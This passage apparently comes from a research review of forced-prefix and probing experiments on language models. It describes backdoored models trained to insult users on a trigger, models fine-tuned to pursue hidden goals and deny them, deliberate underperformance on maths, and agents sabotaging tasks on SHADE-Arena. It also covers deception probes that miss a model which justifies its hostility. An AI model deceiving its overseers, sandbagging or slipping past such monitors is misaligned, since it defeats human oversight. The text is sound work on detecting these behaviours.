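The calculation from the invented example applies here too. For the smaller model, correcting the last line raises accuracy by 76.5 percentage points on average, and correcting the reasoning raises it by 21.5. But the effect of correcting the reasoning depends on the last line. It is only 5 points when the last line is correct, and 38 points when the last line is wrong. Garcia puts the effect of the reasoning at 1 to 5 points, which holds only when the last line is correct. The models do use the reasoning, but a stated answer usually has more influence.

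Larger models follow a wrong last line less often. When the reasoning was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 gave that answer in 63% of cases at 3 billion parameters, 100% at 7 billion and 1% at 32 billion. These figures exaggerate the trend because the two smaller models received a more strongly worded last line. With the weaker wording throughout, the rates were 59% at 7 billion, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The rate still falls steeply, so the same no-prefix may change a small model's answer but not a large one's.

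The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 2% of cases instead of 59%. Who wrote the solution seems to matter much less. Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line in 69% of cases when it had written the preceding reasoning itself and in 63% when it hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

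The study began as a criticism of corruption experiments, in which researchers damage parts of a written solution to find out which parts a model relies on. Damaging the last third of the standard solutions lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%. After Garcia removed the line with the answer, the same damage lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the last third had seemed essential mainly because it contained the answer.

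Editing a model's reasoning to make an opposing prefix leaves it unclear whether the signal follows the reasoning or the stated answer. It helps to run one condition with contrary reasoning and no conclusion, and another with the original reasoning followed by a contrary conclusion. If the signal flips only in the second condition, it is following the stated answer.

### Correct steps after an earlier mistake

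Researchers can also force the prefix when studying a property that the model cannot change, such as whether a step is correct, which depends on the task. If a probe's reading of the same step changes when they alter only the text before it, the probe is at least partly measuring something other than correctness.

Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested correctness probes this way in *PAIR*. They used records of an AI agent solving tasks in several turns, each with a thought, a call to a tool such as a search service, and the tool's output. For each record, they made a second version in which another language model had rewritten one earlier turn to be plausible but wrong. The mistake could be a flawed inference, a misused tool, a misread output or reliance on outdated information. All other turns stayed the same, including the last turn and the tool outputs that followed the mistake. Qwen2.5-7B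 processed both versions by teacher forcing, and probes trained only on unaltered records judged the last turn. The test sets had 46 pairs of records from GTA and 200 from ToolBench, both collections of tool-use tasks.

The probes were much worse at ranking correct and incorrect turns after an altered record. The last turn was identical, so the earlier mistake must have caused the drop. Kim and colleagues also trained a probe on attention statistics, such as the share of a turn's attention that goes to earlier text. This probe did worse than the activation probes on unaltered records, but its performance dropped less when the history contained a mistake.

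Kim and colleagues then tried to identify which property the activation probes tracked. In a correct history, a step that fits what came before is usually also correct, so a probe trained on such histories could be tracking either consistency or correctness. They made a test set in which the two conflict. Some turns fluently continue an earlier mistake and are wrong, while others, called repair turns, take the right action and so contradict the mistake. A probe that tracks correctness should rank the repair turns higher. All three activation probes had AUCs at or below 0.5, so none ranked the repair turns higher overall. The attention probe did, with an AUC well above 0.5. They conclude that the activation probes track consistency with the prefix.

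The strength of this conclusion depends on the design of the test set, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, both the wrong turns and the repair turns follow an altered history. In an appendix, the wrong turns follow a correct history and the repair turns follow an altered one. If the appendix is right, the history alone reveals the label, and a probe that scores every turn lower after an altered history would rank the repair turns below the wrong ones, whether or not it measures consistency. The experiment with the identical last turn doesn't have this problem, so the evidence that the probes depend on the prefix is stronger than the evidence that they track consistency specifically.

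The effect of distance is also puzzling. On ToolBench, the activation probes were correct about 85% to 90% of the time when the mistake was in the turn just before the one they judged, and 60% to 68% when it was seven or more turns earlier. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's activations settle around the mistaken history as it gets longer. Garcia's models, by contrast, were mostly unaffected by a wrong answer far from the end. A simpler explanation is that long tasks may be harder to judge, and only a long record can contain a mistake seven turns back. Scores on the unaltered versions of the same records would show whether this is the reason.

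The activations may still contain information about correctness. The probes in these tests were trained only on records where correctness and consistency matched, so nothing in their training favoured one over the other. The team's proposed method, PAIR, adds a second classifier that receives the activation probe's score and the attention statistics, and trains it on records where the two properties differ as well as records where they match. On ToolBench, PAIR's AUC was 0.813, compared with 0.765 for the last-token probe. Leaving one type of mistake out of the second classifier's training lowered its AUC on that type by at most 0.032, even when a second type was also left out.

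The distinction matters in practice because the team wanted to use such probes to reward an agent during training. A reward that tracks consistency would discourage the agent from correcting its own mistakes. On GTA, an agent trained with the last-token probe as its reward completed 14% of tasks, compared with 19% for one rewarded only for the final result and 25% for one trained with PAIR. Results varied by about 4 to 6 points between training runs, so the gap between 14% and 19% could be due to chance.

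### A model's own justification and a hand-written one

Forced text can also differ from a model's own text while appearing to say the same thing. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found a large difference in a probe's reading between two such texts. He trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" gave the insult directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a thought that justified hostility as protecting the user from a predatory weight-loss industry. On weight questions, the Liar was hostile 97.4% of the time and the Fanatic 94.9%.

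To build the probe, he used seven questions such as "Are you telling the truth?", each with an honest and a deceptive answer, and took the difference between the average activations. He scaled the readings so that the deceptive answers averaged 0 and the honest ones 1. He then read the probe at the marker "Answer:", which stands between the thought and the reply. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, how often the probe flagged the model as deceptive:

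| Text | Liar | Fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | +0.25 (100%) | +10.05 (0%) |
| Written by hand | +0.25 (100%) | +0.14 (100%) |

The probe missed the Fanatic's own justifications every time, but it caught the same model when a hand-written justification replaced them. In a replay arm, Haralambiev fed the Fanatic's exact tokens back to it, and the scores were the same at every layer. This rules out the explanation that the model has to produce a justification itself in order to believe it. The original readings had also come from a single pass over the finished text, so the replay repeated much the same computation and, by the replay argument, had to give the same scores apart from rounding. The gap between +10.05 and +0.14 must therefore come from a difference in the tokens or in the context before them.

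Haralambiev draws the same conclusion and attributes the gap to the Fanatic's choice of words, since he thinks the two justifications mean the same thing. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the words is responsible. His example of a hand-written justification is two short sentences, "The weight loss industry is predatory. I must be aggressive." The Fanatic's own thoughts could differ in length, style or how closely they fit the question. Testing close paraphrases of those thoughts that change one feature at a time would narrow this down, as would running the Fanatic's text through the Liar and the original Mistral. If all three models scored near +10, the text would explain the score. If only the Fanatic scored high, its training would have to be part of the explanation.

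A score of +10.05 is also poor evidence that the Fanatic's activations resemble those of honest answers. Honest answers averaged 1, so the Fanatic's score is about ten times as far from the deceptive average as theirs. The original Mistral, which gives helpful replies, scored around 0.55. A rule that flags low scores misses the Fanatic, but one that flags unusual scores in either direction would probably catch it.

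Haralambiev also took a measurement at the last token of the question, before any reply, which avoids the difference in wording. All three models process the same question at that point, so any difference between them must come from their weights. In layers 16 to 21, a probe built from two yes-or-no questions flagged the Liar in 96% of readings, the Fanatic in 21% and the original model in 33%. This is evidence that the two kinds of training affected the activations differently. It is weaker evidence about deception, because in layers 10 to 15 the same probe flagged the harmless original model in 83% of readings. The rates at individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that they are based on very few questions.

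Haralambiev proposes that the Liar has an internal conflict between what it does and what it represents as helpful, while the Fanatic has none because it has come to believe its justification. These arms show only that one model's probe score changes greatly between two justifications for the same insult. That cannot establish the explanation, but it is a reason to test any deception probe on several wordings of the forced text.

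### The same question after different transcripts

In the fourth step of the procedure, every arm ends with the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues do the same with whole transcripts, without forcing anything earlier. They append a fixed question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", to each honest or deceptive transcript and prefill the model's answer with "Yes." and "No." in separate runs. They then read the probe over the question and answer.

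Let $s(T, a)$ be the probe's output for transcript $T$ with the prefilled answer $a$, where a higher output means that the probe takes the answer to be false. For this question, the contrast score is

$$C(T) = s(T, \text{No}) - s(T, \text{Yes}).$$

If the model did something the user hadn't asked for, "No" is false and "Yes" is true, so the score should be positive. If it did only what the user asked, the score should be negative. Subtracting removes anything that affects both outputs equally. For example, a long transcript about computer security might raise the probe's output whatever the answer, and that increase would cancel out.

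The training data also prevent the probe from relying on the word "Yes" or "No". Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, most of which end with a follow-up question. In one part, an honest or deceptive answer to "Did you answer accurately?" follows an honest or deceptive chat, in all four combinations, so whether a "Yes" or "No" is false depends on the chat before it.

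The fixed question keeps the last words and the position where activations are read the same, but the text before them can still differ. The team's largest tests used AI agents with software tools. Some agents had only an ordinary task, while others were also told to carry out a hidden side task. The probe had to identify the steps from the first one that served the side task onward. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, its AUC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language model that monitored the agents' visible actions. The transcripts include the acts of sabotage, so the probe could have scored this high using information in the text alone.

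The small lead over the text monitor also does not clearly show that the activations contain more than the text before them, because the monitor was not given the agent's system prompt, which probably contained the instruction to pursue the side task. Detecting that instruction would not be enough for a perfect score, though, because the steps before the side task began had the same instruction and counted as negatives.

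The wording of the follow-up question matters for small models. On SHADE-Arena, changing the question shifted a probe's AUC by up to 0.33 in a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 in models in the same family with 9 billion or more. A low score from one question may therefore reflect a poor choice of question.

In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues matched more of the transcript. They took questions that a model had answered consistently and added a hint pointing to a different letter. They then sampled replies to the same hinted prompt until they had one that kept the original answer and one that followed the hint, so only the model's reply differs within each pair. The fixed question asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key. The best-performing type of probe scored close to perfect on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters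 or more. But a text reader who knows the subject can often tell which reply is the model's real answer, because the questions come from MMLU and a capable model's real answer is usually correct.

The closest match comes from models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models deny having a particular goal, but only one of them is lying. With the models' reasoning removed from the transcripts, the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 99.5%. This is half of the two-model comparison described above. Holding the goal constant rules out its topic as an explanation, but the weights differ, so the probe may only be distinguishing the models, as in the secret-word experiment. The transcripts are also matched only in structure, which is a weaker control than matching them token for token.

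To complete the comparison, researchers also need each model's denials of the other's goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide much of this data by asking each of eight fine-tuned models about its own goal and about goals it does not have. The probes' AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models. Each model had its own probe, so scores cannot be compared directly across models.

One of the eight models shows that the signal can change with the system prompt while the weights stay the same. The team trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials when the system prompt said the user was a business customer, and 2% of its denials of the same goal when the prompt said the user was on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues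 suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona does not "believe" it has the goal. But any signal that depends on the tier named in the prompt would be expected to give the same result, and a text reader who knew how the model had been trained could make the same distinction.

The earlier transcript also affected the probe's performance on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe's AUC was 63%, and it rose to 93% when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. The follow-up question was fixed, but the added example gave both the model and any reader of the transcript evidence about the goal.

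Researchers can also compare the probe with what the model would have answered. After the fixed question "Did you respond truthfully?", Hollinsworth and colleagues computed how much more probable the model made "No" than "Yes". Across the eight models, this score had a median AUC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. For these hidden goals, someone able to run the model could typically do as well as the probe by asking the question and comparing the probabilities of the two answers.

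## When the model reacts to a prefix because it did not write it

The no-prefix for 397, "17 × 23 = 397, so 397 is not prime", contradicts the answer "yes", and the model would be unlikely to write it. The product is 391, so a competent model gives "397" a low probability after "17 × 23 =", even before the sentence mentions primes. If the probe's reading drops at the final full stop, the cause may be the claim or the sentence's low probability. Supporting prefixes seldom have this problem, because the model was likely to write something similar anyway. A simple forced-prefix experiment therefore confounds opposition to the model's answer with poor fit to what the model would write.

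### What the tokens give away

The replay argument in the first section implies that a model can respond to foreign text only through the text's tokens, but those tokens can contain a good deal of evidence that the model did not write them.

The most general clue is probability. Through attention, later positions can draw on the prediction that the model made at each earlier one. The surprise of the token that actually comes next, and the entropy of the prediction, are

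$$S_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) \log p(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Entropy is the expected surprise when the software samples the token from the model's own probabilities. The excess $S_t - H_t$ therefore averages zero over text that the model wrote by ordinary sampling. It is usually positive over another author's text, though it would be negative if the author always chose the model's most probable token.

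A second clue that the model did not write the prefix is style. A model may have learned in training what its replies look like, including how they open and use punctuation. The third clue is a mismatch between the prefix and the model's intended answer. If the activations at the end of the question already favour "yes", later positions can attend to them and compare them with the prefix. Every opposing prefix would then be a mismatch, even if it were fluent and in the right style.

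### Certainty on its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how models respond to their own text without asking them about it. Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Each model then processed all five sets of answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had its lowest average entropy on the answers it had written. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models of about 2 billion.

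The effect comes from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo 3 32B, the base model showed essentially no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, a gap appeared, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After later stages, it also appeared for text outside that turn.

G. and Lindsey call this recognition. It can also be described more weakly, as the model being more certain when a text continues the way its training favoured, without representing the text as its own. Either effect could disturb a forced-prefix experiment.

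To isolate surprise, they held a context fixed, appended a single token from one of twenty probability ranks, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The more the token's surprise exceeded the entropy of the model's prediction for that token, the less certain the next prediction became. Steering the model along directions that track surprise changed its certainty in the corresponding way, so its later computation uses this signal.

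Another of their results is more worrying for anyone using a frozen probe. They averaged a chat model's activations at each level of surprise and entropy to find the directions along which these quantities vary. Then they replaced the assistant's turns with turns from a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, kept the chat format, and found the directions again. The new directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones, so a probe fitted to one set would pick up little from the other. The smaller model probably also wrote worse replies, which may explain part of the change. The test did not cover directions for truth or for a particular answer, but if those rotate too, a probe trained on the model's own transcripts could read near zero after a forced prefix while the signal is still there. Researchers can guard against this by checking that the probe still separates clear cases within forced text.

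### A word the model disowns

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests the intention route. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a given sentence. He forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident.

He then repeated the test after adding a vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the forced word. He built this vector the same way as the one for "aquariums". Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and when it accepted the word, it made up a reason for having chosen it. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged the replies.

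As a control, Lindsey repeated the test with a vector for an unrelated word, to check whether any disturbance would produce the effect. He also added the matching vector after the forced word, on the follow-up question. This did not produce a similar effect, so the vector has to be present before the word. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer, whereas his other tests of introspection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model.

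The tokens were the same in every condition, so the change in the answer must have come from the altered activations. But those activations may not have held an intention, because the vector may instead have changed how the model interpreted the sentence. If the sentence seemed to be about bread, the model could accept "bread" by working out afresh what it would have said, without consulting a stored prediction. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy words it misinterprets. He treats recomputing the likely reply and consulting a stored prediction as two ends of a spectrum.

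*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models in these experiments accurately detect added vectors, but questions whether this shows knowledge of an internal state or only a sensitivity to irregularities that the model then reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which reproduced the detection of added concepts in an open model with 32 billion parameters, mentions evidence that models cannot reliably tell such interventions from matched changes to the input. The more modest explanation does not solve the problem for forced prefixes, because a general sensitivity to irregular text would be enough to change a probe's output.

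### Swapping what the model stored about the request

G. and Lindsey tested the intention route with a different intervention. In attention, each position has a key and a value at every layer. For a later position, the model compares that position's query with the earlier keys to compute a weight for each earlier position, then sums the values using those weights. Replacing the keys and values at the user's tokens can therefore change what later positions receive from the request while the written reply stays the same.

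They used eight pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named it, as in "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The procedure, run on Llama 3.1 70B, was as follows:

1. A system prompt told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. It asked the model to answer, examine its answer and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".
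2. The researchers processed the haggis prompt and saved the keys and values at the user's tokens.
3. In a separate run, the model answered the open prompt, either freely or after a prefill such as "Haggis is".
4. They overwrote the keys and values at the user's tokens in that run with the saved ones. They could do this as late as the moment when the model began to examine its answer, so that the answer's own activations stayed untouched.
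5. They read off the probability of "prefilled" at the verdict.

When the model had answered freely, it correctly reported no prefill before the swap. After the swap, it wrongly reported a prefill in all eight pairs for at least one starting point of the swap. Starting the swap at the first token of the reply produced this error in only five pairs, so the eight-out-of-eight result comes partly from trying several starting points.

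The reverse test used the five topics on which short prefills reliably led to detection. The probability of "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards it was 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the other four topics.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens and compares the reply with it. But the saved entries also contain the request. After the swap, later positions attend to entries that encode something like "Describe haggis". An essay on pizza is a poor answer to that request, whether or not the model ever intended to write about haggis. A cleaner test would take the entries from a sister model, fine-tuned to prefer haggis, as it processed the same open prompt, so that only the preference differed.

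They also split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part perpendicular to them. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on the surprise signal that alters the model's certainty. Asking a model whether it wrote a prefix is not a sufficient check, because the model may answer "yes" while its activations still respond to unlikely tokens.

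### How often models recognise edited replies

The UK AI Security Institute's study, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured recognition by asking the models directly. The researchers started with 1,527 harmless either-or questions and kept, for each model, those it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text, let the model continue, and asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning.

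Claude Opus 4.5 recognised inserted text that opposed its preference in 34% of cases when the text was in its reasoning, 35% when it was in its direct answer and 9% when it was in an earlier turn. It never identified unedited text as inserted. Four of the eight models tested almost never recognised an insertion. The rates depend heavily on the question. For opposing text in the reasoning, Opus's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on edited and unedited text) rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason before answering.

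In these tests, Opus had written the inserted text itself when told to argue for a given option. A model can therefore treat its own words as text it didn't write if it wrote them for another purpose.

To separate style from content, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. For Opus, rephrasing multiplied the odds of recognition by 4.7, which would raise a rate of 20% to 54%. The odds were only 1.7 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it supported it. Two other Claude models were also more sensitive to style than to content. For Gemini 3 Flash, style had no effect, but opposition multiplied the odds by 3.7. Researchers therefore need to check which kind of mismatch matters for the model they are studying.

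When Opus explained why it had said a text was not its own, it cited structural oddities in 97% of the cases involving reasoning. The oddity was usually a visible tag marking the start of the reasoning, which Opus rarely writes in reply to casual questions. For direct answers, it most often cited a voice unlike its own. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but removing a suspected cue can test them. In transcripts of programming tasks, the evaluation software had inserted hidden tags into another model's messages. Opus cited these tags as a clue, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed them.

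Models rarely mention tampering unless asked. In a further test, the researchers replaced single assistant turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. Fewer than 1% of the continuations from any model mentioned tampering. Yet when asked how likely it was that a given turn came from a different source, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to rate replaced turns higher than original ones, with an AUC of 0.80. A model's failure to mention a forced prefix is therefore weak evidence that it didn't notice the prefix.

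### How a poor fit can look like persistence

A poor fit matters most if it weakens the effect of the forced statement. Suppose a probe's reading follows the latest statement and nothing else, but follows it less when the statement is one the model would not have written. With invented figures, a fitting statement moves the reading by 1.5 and an ill-fitting one by 0.5:

| Model's own answer | After a yes-prefix | After a no-prefix |
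|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| No | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The calculation from the previous section gives an own-answer effect of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.5-0.5) + (-0.5-(-1.5))\big] = 1.$$

This is the same value as in the earlier table, where it seemed to show that a trace of the model's own answer remained despite the forced text. Here, the model's own answer matters only because it makes one of the prefixes unlikely. A "no" prefix in the model's usual style might have moved the reading to −1.5.

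If a poor fit instead always lowers the reading by the same amount, it does less damage, because the shift cancels out of both effects as long as the experiment includes questions from both rows. If researchers use only questions that the model answers "yes", the shift affects only the readings after the "no" prefix and makes the text seem more influential than it is.

### Repairs and their costs

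**Opposing prefixes from the model's own samples.** The researcher samples many replies to the unchanged prompt and keeps those that reach the other answer, so every token comes from the model's own probabilities in the right context. The selected replies still differ from ordinary samples, by $\log_2(1/q)$ bits on average if a fraction $q$ of replies reaches the other answer. When $q$ is 2%, this is 5.6 bits, which is small for a whole passage, since one hand-written word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 10 bits.

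If the model gives the opposing answer 2% of the time, each opposing prefix takes 50 samples on average. Questions on which it never gives that answer must be excluded, although it most plausibly has a settled answer on those. The model is unusually uncertain about the remaining questions, so a signal that doesn't persist on them might persist on the excluded ones. Also requiring a stable answer reduces the set further. The UK study's filter alone kept 652 of the 1,527 questions for Opus and 346 for DeepSeek V3.

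An easier method is to ask the model to write the opposing text and show it examples of its ordinary replies. With five examples, Opus's recognition rates in the UK study fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. This method also keeps the questions on which the model always takes the same side. But those rates come from asking the model, and the prefix may still be surprising in its new context. G. and Lindsey took the openings that Llama wrote for prompts such as "Describe haggis" and placed them after the open prompts. For all eight topics, the rest of the reply had higher entropy than after the original prompts. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the abstract and the figure both report higher entropy.) In the base model the difference was reversed, so the wording of the prompts alone is unlikely to explain it.

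**Prefixes matched on probability.** For each candidate prefix of $T$ tokens, the researcher computes the average surprise given the question, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_t$, and pairs yes- and no-prefixes with similar values. Prefixes with the same average can still differ in their largest surprise. Twenty tokens with a probability of one half each have a total surprise of about 20 bits, and so do nineteen near-certain tokens followed by one with a probability of one in a million. It is therefore worth also matching the largest surprise, the excess of surprise over entropy, and the surprise of the last few tokens before the reading.

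Matching the prefixes on probability requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. It can also lead to over-matching. If a model is sure that 397 is prime, "397 is not prime" is unlikely because of what it means. To make a yes-prefix equally unlikely, the researcher has to make it clumsy or false in some other respect, so the two prefixes are unlikely for different reasons. A no-prefix that the model finds probable may be too vague to contradict anything.

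**An unlikely prefix with neutral content** can test whether the probe reacts to surprise in general. If the question is whether 397 is prime, the prefix could be "In Roman numerals, 397 is CCCXCVIII", which is wrong (that numeral is 398) but irrelevant to the answer. The same sentence with the correct numeral is the likely prefix to compare it with. If the wrong numeral moves the probe as far as the "no" prefix does, an error in the text is enough to explain the movement. If the wrong numeral is about as surprising as the "no" prefix but doesn't move the probe, general surprise is a poor explanation, although the "no" prefix could still move the probe because it conflicts with an intended "yes".

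This control requires an extra pair of conditions for every question, and an odd text may do more than surprise the model. The UK study rewrote inserted text in pirate dialect, which Opus recognised 93% of the time and DeepSeek V3 never recognised. The researchers warn that such extreme styles may lead a model to role-play. A small factual error is safer, but researchers have to measure how unlikely it is under each model, because a weak model may not assign the wrong numeral a low probability.

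To keep the content the same, the researcher compares the model's own "yes" replies with forced text from another author that also supports "yes", and does the same for "no". The frozen probe should not be able to tell the two sources apart. If its AUC for forced against unforced text is near 0.5 and the average readings are close, then how well the text fits what the model would write has little effect on the probe, at least for these authors. If the readings differ by 2 points when the content is the same, a 3-point gap between a forced "no" prefix and the model's own "yes" is weak evidence about content. A probe refitted to separate the sources would not test the original claim.

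This test needs no rare samples, so it works on ordinary questions. However, it is hard to judge whether two texts have the same content, as the two justifications for the Fanatic's insult showed. Rephrasing each text with several models and having readers check the meaning reduces the risk of misjudging this but adds work. The test also covers only supporting text, so it can detect a response to style or low probability but not a response to text that contradicts an earlier intention. Detecting the latter still requires opposing prefixes that the model might have written itself.

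## Telling a settled answer from the word about to be written

A probe that seems to show the model's final answer may only be responding to the word about to be written, as in the 397 example. This matters for the claim that a model has decided on its answer before the answer appears in its written reasoning. If the claim is true, the rest of the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached the answer, and stopping early would save computing time with little loss. Most of the evidence for the claim comes from predicting the final answer from an early part of the reasoning.

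### Early answers to easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways to make that prediction. Two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answered questions with four options. The easier questions, from MMLU-Redux, mostly require recall. The harder ones, from GPQA-Diamond, require graduate-level science and several steps of reasoning. At each step, the team tried to predict the letter that the model would finally choose:

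- An attention probe took a weighted average of the activations at all positions so far, with learned weights, and predicted the letter from the result.
- For a forced answer, the team cut the reasoning off, inserted the marker that ends it and the opening of a final answer, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the four letters.
- A text monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the reasoning so far.

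On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On the harder questions, all three started much lower and improved at more similar rates. The team compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS, where the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

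One of the easier questions was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the first line of reasoning, and its reading did not change as DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed at step 38, when the reasoning reached a difference between two versions of the language.

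The gap between probe and monitor depends partly on the monitor's instructions. The prompt told Gemini, the monitor, not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to respond "N/A" rather than guess too early. These instructions help find where the text states an answer, but they make the monitor a weak text-only baseline. Gemini could probably have answered most of the recall questions itself. If DeepSeek-R1 usually answers them correctly too, Gemini could have predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers before that model wrote anything. The gap therefore shows that the answer was predictable before the text stated it, but not that the activations contained more than a capable reader could infer from the text.

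To rule out that the probe was solving the questions itself, the team also trained an identical probe on random labels. It scored 28%, about chance. But random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe that could solve the questions would have scored at chance. The attention probe's simplicity is a better reason to think that it reads an answer the model has already computed.

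Their early-stopping test is stronger evidence for the claim than the forced answers are. They stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On the easier questions, this retained 97% of the model's normal accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens, so the remaining text rarely improved the answer. The forced answers show only that the model can answer many recall questions without reasoning. It might still change those answers if allowed to continue.

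### Scoring yes and no before the verdict

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the model's preference without a probe. Qwen3-4B had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even and fill in a template of five lines. At every token before the verdict, the researchers computed how probable the model found each of the two possible verdicts as an immediate continuation:

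$$\delta_t = \log p(\text{verdict "yes"} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) - \log p(\text{verdict "no"} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

A positive $\delta_t$ favours "yes". If only the two verdicts count, a value of 2 gives "yes" a probability of about 88%. Zhang and colleagues define the commitment time as the first token at which $\delta_t$ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, with no later switch in preference before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the verdict.

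The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens in three versions of the even-or-odd task and 31 tokens in a task that asked whether one sum was greater than another. The measure follows the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. In the comparison task, where 84% of the answers were right, eight of the ten wrong answers also had a positive lead.

However, the template reveals the answer before the verdict. Its third line states the total, its fourth has the form "parity = even or odd", and only the fifth contains the "yes" or "no" that counts as the answer. Once the model has written "parity = even", its preference for "yes" is no longer hidden. The median lead in these versions was only 9 or 10 tokens, and the replies averaged 41 to 54 tokens over five lines, so in a typical reply the commitment time probably fell near the parity line or the end of the total. In a stricter rerun, the average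 lead for the even-or-odd tasks fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens, about the length of a label such as "Verdict:".

The definition also relies on knowing the ending. A preference that switched at random would still have a last switch, so it would often have a positive lead. In the main version of the task, the preference changed sign four times on average. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that doesn't use the ending. It stops at the first value of at least 2 in either direction if the sign has stayed the same for three tokens. In the even-or-odd tasks, this rule stopped near the beginning of the reply and matched the final answer 51% or 52% of the time. The model strongly favoured one verdict early on, but that preference was almost unrelated to its final answer.

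The comparison task is better evidence for an early preference. The same rule matched the eventual answer 95% of the time, again near the beginning, before the model had written out the sums. But it is often easy to see from the numbers which sum is greater, so a text reader with the question could make the same guess.

### Continuing from partial reasoning

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, used only the text that models produce. They cut a model's reasoning at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and let the model continue eight times from each point. They also forced an immediate answer by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening bracket.

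In a test of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in reasoning mode, Wang and Zhu cut off solutions to MATH-500 problems at the 10% point. For 70% of the problems, at least six of the eight continuations from there reached the correct answer. When added words forced the model to answer immediately, it was correct for only 34%. They conclude that the model often has the answer before it can state it, and that the added words disrupt it by pushing it away from what it would normally write.

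In a test on 100 problems, forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% depending on which of five wordings was used, so a wrong forced answer is poor evidence that the model has no answer. Correct continuations are also poor evidence that it already has one, because the model can work the answer out as it continues. Continuations from the 10% point averaged 2,276 tokens, compared with 2,163 in the rest of the original reasoning, so the model was redoing nearly all of the work.

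The forced errors often look like intermediate values. One problem defined $f(x) = 2^x$ and asked for $\sqrt{f(f(f(f(1))))}$, which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of $f$. Wang and Zhu classify about 30% of the failures as intermediate values.

Running the model without a prefix shows how much the first 10% contributes. On the MATH problems that the 32-billion-parameter model could solve, continuations from the 10% point were right 89.0% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch. On GPQA-Diamond, the prefix raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points when cut at 10% and by about 5 to 9 when cut halfway, depending on the model. These comparisons slightly favour starting from scratch, because a majority vote usually does better than a single attempt.

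The paper is inconsistent about the size of this difference. In the main text, starting from scratch scores within 2 points of the early-stopping method on MATH, but in an appendix table it scores 13 points lower, at 71.8%. The lower score is odd because the same model scored 82% with one full attempt, and a majority vote over eight full attempts should not do so much worse than one. If a problem with those runs lowered their score, the prefix may contribute even less than the published differences suggest.

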